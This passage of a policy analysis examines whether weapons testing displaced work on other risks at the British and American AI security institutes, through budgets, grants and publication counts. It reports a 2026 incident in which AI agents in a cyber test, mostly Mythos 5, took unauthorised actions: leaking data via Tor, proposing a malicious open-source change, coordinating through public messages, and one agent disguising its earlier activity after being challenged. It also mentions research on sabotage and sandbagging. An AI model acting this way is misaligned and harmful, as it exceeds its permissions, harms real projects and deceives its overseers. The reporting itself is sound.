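Another decision that autumn could matter more. In October Trump announced a separate "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Giella describes a task force with nearly the same name under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. If the task force takes charge of security testing, the institute could lose influence without any change to its written mission.

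### Disagreement over the motive

Hogarth, still the British institute's chair, said in the February 2025 press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The membership of the Taskforce's advisory board and the misuse workstreams the institute first chose support his claim for chemistry, biology and cyber. But if the institute could do all this work under its old name, the work alone can't explain why the government changed the name when it did.

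Meyer thought Britain was falling into line with the new American administration. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January. In the week of the renaming, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle's exclusion of bias and freedom of speech also fits this explanation, because Trump's officials often complained about diversity policies and censorship.

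This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle gave a different reason, that the new name matched what the public would expect of such an institute. He also kept loss of control among the institute's subjects, which Vance's speech gave him no reason to do. More than three months later, the Trump administration was still planning to use "safety" in the American institute's name. The timing and the exclusions suggest that the change was partly meant for Washington, but there is little sign that Washington determined what the institute studied.

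Khlaaf (2025) argued that the partnership with Dstl showed the government turning its attention to the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security services. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large AI companies. Khlaaf warned that such systems themselves endanger national security, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf also warned that a superficial check "under the banner of security" could make these systems look ready for military use when they were not.

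The partnership is weak evidence for this because Dstl's role was in dual-use science, where the concern is misuse by attackers. Checking whether an army can rely on a model requires different tests, and it was not among the six areas in the institute's May 2025 agenda.

Khlaaf's other concern, that evaluators should be insulated from partnerships with industry, is harder to dismiss. In the same press release as the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working closely with the institute. Because the institute tests Anthropic's models, the agreement created a conflict of interest that would have existed under either name. Anthropic's support for the AI Biosecurity Lab has since added to it.

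## Did chemistry and biology crowd out other risks?

Chemistry and biology crowded out another risk only if that risk would otherwise have received more money, staff, testing time or attention. A large biology programme alone does not prove this. In a hypothetical example, an institute's budget rises from £20 million to £60 million, and biology's part of it rises from £5 million to £20 million. The other subjects' share falls from 75% to 67%, but their funding rises from £15 million to £40 million. If ministers agreed to the larger budget partly because they feared biological weapons, the other subjects benefited from that fear too.

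People who say that weapons testing displaced other work can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chem-bio testing took money and staff | Budgets showing that other teams shrank or lost posts as the chem-bio team grew | Growth in the other teams at the same time |
| It took testing time before releases | Records of staff shortening or dropping other tests to finish chem-bio ones | Separate teams testing the same model at once |
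| It took political attention | Ministers or committees dropping other risks to deal with weapons | Rising attention to several risks together |
| It set the standard of evidence | Officials rejecting work on a risk because nobody had measured uplift | Funding for risks that researchers study in other ways |

Neither institute publishes its spending by risk area or a log of its tests, so the evidence on money and testing time is indirect.

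### Money and staff in Britain

The UK institute has grown quickly. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science and technology department (DSIT) had one AI researcher, according to the institute's May 2024 progress report. By then the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. DSIT reported in its 2025 to 2026 accounts that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

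Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allocated £240 million to the institute in 2025. Spread evenly over four years, that would be £60 million a year. This fits ABC News's estimate that the American institute's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British budget.

An organisation growing at this rate can hire biologists without dismissing anyone else. Those posts could still have gone to other subjects, so chemistry and biology may have crowded out other risks, but work on those risks is more likely to have been delayed than lost. By November 2024 AISI had built tests covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society.

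According to its May 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute chooses subjects by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to deal with it. Biological weapons fit all three criteria well, but so do cyberattacks and loss of control. That year the institute also started work on societal resilience, which includes problems such as overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market. It probably would not have started a team on such a different subject if weapons testing had been taking every spare post.

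The institute's grants favour other risks too.

| Programme | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Making AI systems behave as intended | Up to £27 million from several funders, with 60 projects in the first round |
| Systemic safety grants | Society's resilience to AI | 20 projects, with up to £200,000 available for each |
| Challenge Fund | Misuse, critical systems and public confidence | £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project |

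Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the last of these. If the first 60 alignment projects received all £27 million, they would average £450,000 each, more than the institute paid for its 12-week contract with Gryphon in 2024. The systemic safety grants cost at most £4 million.

However, grants are a poor guide to total spending. An outside academic can do alignment research on an ordinary grant, but much of the biology requires people with security clearance and sometimes a wet lab, so the institute pays for it in other ways. The government has promised £100 million to the AI Biosecurity Lab, nearly three times the maximum value of the three grant programmes combined. That money is for biology but not for testing models, and nothing suggests it came out of the institute's budget.

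### Testing time before a release

Access to an unreleased model lasts for a limited time, so tests can compete even when money is plentiful. If four teams have ten days with a model and can all work at once, each gets the full ten days. But if the developer limits the total number of requests, or the teams share a few engineers, more testing by one team leaves less capacity for the others.

Automated biology tests take little time to run. If a model answers 280 questions ten times each, a computer can quickly collect and mark the 2,800 answers. Human uplift studies take far more staff time, but they rarely fit into the period before a release, so they compete with work on other risks mostly for staff and money rather than for pre-release testing time.

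Cyber tests probably use more computing than biology tests, because an agent may take many steps to work through an attack and does better when allowed more computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If the two subjects compete for computing before a release, cyber is more likely to displace biology than the reverse.

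British testing is known to have been interrupted twice. One interruption came when the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to hold back new models. The other, which lasted longer, followed a cyber test that went wrong. Neither resulted from a choice between risks.

### The cyber incident and the pause

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour, they had stopped every run of the test and isolated the machines involved. They also cut internal access to the most capable models.

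The test compared an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. Staff had used seven models in the 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

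AISI gave several causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs staff had misconfigured the instructions, which made it appear impossible for the agent to succeed within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. Staff had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and no system monitored the runs live. The institute had accepted open internet access for weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

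The AI Security Institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing about nine weeks after the alert, when it had completed only the first phase of its security work.

The incident also shows that spending on one risk can produce evidence about another. Staff set out to measure hacking ability and instead obtained the institute's clearest evidence that an agent would deceive real people without being told to. They then investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did and ran simulations of GPT-6 Astra. Chem-bio tests are less likely to produce evidence about other risks, since most measure what a model knows or how much it helps a person, not what it does when working alone.

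### Counting the UK institute's publications

Another way to compare subjects is to count the posts on the AI Security Institute's website, which listed 97 between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. The institute labels posts by team, but some labels cover several subjects. "Red Team", for example, includes work on both safeguards and alignment. The count below therefore groups posts by the main subject of each title and summary.

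| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Autonomy, alignment and control | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Persuasion and society | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Methods, tools, several subjects or news | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

Some items could have been classified differently. The incident report, for instance, is under autonomy, though it concerns a cyber test. The count also gives a short announcement the same weight as two years of results.

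Only three posts are mainly about chemistry and biology. Two, both published on 26 October 2026, have the label "Chem-Bio". The third, from 2024, is about evaluating AI as a scientific assistant. At least four of the general posts also cover chemistry or biology, including the summary of the Frontier AI Trends Report.

The institute often withholds its chem-bio results, which biases the count heavily against chem-bio. Suppose, using invented percentages, it publishes 80% of its finished cyber work and 10% of its chem-bio work. The ten cyber posts would then represent about 12 pieces of work, and the three chem-bio posts would represent 30. The count therefore cannot establish which programme is larger.

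A change within one subject is more informative, as long as the institute has been about equally secretive about that subject throughout. The count also shows what the public and outside researchers can learn from the institute, and by that measure chemistry and biology have crowded out very little.

### The other risks in turn

Bias has disappeared from the institute's published work, with no mention in any of the 97 titles or summaries. Ministers excluded the subject in 2025, and a larger budget would not have changed their decision, so biology did not crowd it out by taking its funding.

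Work on persuasion and other social effects has continued and grown slightly. On 4 December 2025 the journal *Science* published the AI Security Institute's study of how conversational AI persuades people, based on large-scale experiments. In 2026 the institute wrote about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, and about whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common office tasks. The early experiments on career advice and stereotyped images tested whether AI treats groups of people unequally, but the later work is mostly about what users believe and do.

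Posts about autonomy and loss of control have increased the most steadily, from one in 2024 to seven and then 11. The institute has built software for testing ways to control untrustworthy agents, and has studied whether models would sabotage safety research or hide their abilities during a test. Its £27 million alignment programme is the largest of its three grant programmes.

The institute's posts on cyber rose suddenly, from none in 2025 to nine in the first ten months of 2026. Four of the 11 posts on autonomy also concerned cyber tests, bringing the total to 13 of the 29 posts on a specific subject, or 45%. Every time the institute announced how capable a particular model was in 2026, the subject was cyber. These announcements covered Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K3. The focus on cyber has continued since the count ended.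 On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range the institute had built.

Cyber work is prominent partly because its results are easier to publish, but the danger has also become more urgent. Models can now carry out whole attacks on practice networks, and the institute has something new to report with each release. If any subject is now taking staff and computing power from the others in Britain, it is most likely cyber. The evidence does not support the broad claim that chemistry and biology pushed other risks out of the British programme, though some teams might have grown faster without the chemical and biological work.

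### The critics and political attention

Some critics think governments neglect present harms because they focus on future disasters. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made this objection when Britain renamed its institute, and Kyle replied that other government programmes were dealing with bias. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, later raised a more specific harm in Parliament. She complained that the institute's analysis "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", according to Westminster Brief, which carries records of debates. Grok is xAI's chatbot. The minister replied that a number of these cases were already illegal, that the government would enforce the law, and that it was discussing further policy.

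Dodds was asking whether Britain should give up its voluntary approach, so this complaint is mainly about the institute's lack of power. Even moving all its biologists to work on images would not have given it the power to stop a release. In December 2025, the institute published its approach to preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, a related problem.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained instead about the difficulty of getting a meeting with the institute. On 7 September its chair wrote to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the committee had been asking for one since July, for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. The institute had just offered a date, but it fell in a parliamentary recess. In August the institute was dealing with the worst incident in its history. That is a simpler explanation for the delay than the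 other possibility, that jobs matter less to the institute than weapons.

Political attention to the institute as a whole has increased. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would move from the science and technology department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would bring all of its subjects closer to the prime minister. The security chiefs' warnings about biological weapons and the year's advances in hacking may both have contributed to the move.

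Other critics think the focus on human attackers draws attention away from the danger that AI systems themselves will escape control. MIRI made a mild version of this argument in its 2024 comments on the American guidance, with little success. The British minister Narayan answered the objection more directly in March 2026, when he told Parliament that the institute was studying both the abilities that could help AI evade human control and the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions.

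In public, biosecurity specialists have argued more about which biological work governments should do than about the size of the institutes' biology budgets. The Johns Hopkins center did so over specialised biological models, and O'Brien did so over medical stockpiles. On this view, testing chatbots may be crowding out other kinds of biosecurity work.

The UK AI Security Institute has partly met the request about specialised models. One of its two October 2026 posts examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous data before training. The institute found this safeguard effective, but it may not last if someone trains the model further. The other post described tests of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to the original tools will protect less than it appears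 to.

### Whether biology set the standard of evidence

Chemical and biological testing could also have affected work on other risks without taking any of its funding. If officials became used to expert baselines and uplift studies, they might have dismissed a danger that researchers could not measure the same way.

The UK institute shows some sign of this influence. In May 2025 its cyber team planned to compare less skilled people who had AI with people who had only the internet. The criminal misuse team planned a similar comparison, with experts writing the marking scheme. Both designs closely resemble a biological uplift study. But medicine and the social sciences had long used controlled comparisons, so both teams might have chosen this method anyway.

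Measuring uplift makes much less sense for loss of control, where there may be no human attacker to help. For that risk, the AI Security Institute borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. Its human influence team uses experiments and surveys. The institute has funded both subjects generously, so a risk does not need an uplift score to get attention in Britain.

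Measurability does not easily explain why ministers excluded bias. Biology had an early advantage because its questions gave clear scores, but the gap in career advice between richer and poorer teenagers was just as clear. The American phrase "demonstrable risks" is closer to a formal standard of evidence, but it is undefined, so outsiders cannot tell whether a risk failed the standard or officials did not want to pursue it.

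### The smaller American budget

Trade-offs are much sharper in the United States. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2026 financial year. IFP, an American think tank that works on innovation policy, puts the budget at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and nothing else. A biology team of five would take 18% of that $10 million, whereas five people would be less than 5% of the UK institute's technical staff.

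The institute's agreement with Signature Science to develop chemical and biological tests has a ceiling of $3 million, or 30% of one year's appropriation. The institute may spread the orders over several years or never reach the ceiling. But if it spent the full amount in one year, its work on other subjects would almost certainly suffer.

The American institute avoids some of this cost by relying on other agencies. IFP expects it to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats with partners such as the energy and homeland security departments, so it needs to employ fewer specialists. Chemistry and biology may therefore take up less of its budget than their position in its mission suggests.

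The administration's plans for expansion do not favour biology either. NIST asked to raise the institute's budget from $11 million to $27 million in the 2027 financial year and to add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the new total at $28 million. The justification lists cyber and chem-bio threats together, but the new posts include two senior specialists in cyber offence and none with biology or chemistry in the title. Two posts for physical scientists could go to chemists. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million was for rapid testing. The other $5 million was for researching and publishing evaluations, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

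In the same request, NIST proposed cutting its separate biotechnology programme by 35%, from $58.4 million to $38 million. That programme develops measurements and standards for making medicines and other products. The cut would not directly affect tests of AI models, but it would leave the institute with fewer biologists at NIST to consult.

NIST expected to publish four evaluations of frontier models in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it. At four reports a year, the institute cannot cover weapons, hacking, Chinese models and hidden backdoors in separate reports each time an important model appears. Even these targets may now be optimistic. One of the institute's last published tests, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint assessment with the British that appeared in July. ABC News reports that by August Congress was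 asking why the institute had stopped making its findings public.

Crowding out is more plausible in the United States than in Britain, but chemistry and biology are not the most likely cause. Officials removed autonomous behaviour and civil rights from the U.S. institute's stated examples and added tasks on foreign competition. Much of the testing it has published since concerns Chinese models. These newer duties may also be taking staff time away from biology.

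More money would ease the problem for every subject. IFP thinks the institute needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. With $26 million, it could run basic tests for weapons and cyber risks but would have to neglect many of its other tasks. IFP calculates that the institute would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its own.

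Congress has considered much smaller sums. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered amendments to authorise $100 million and remove the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the institute would need.
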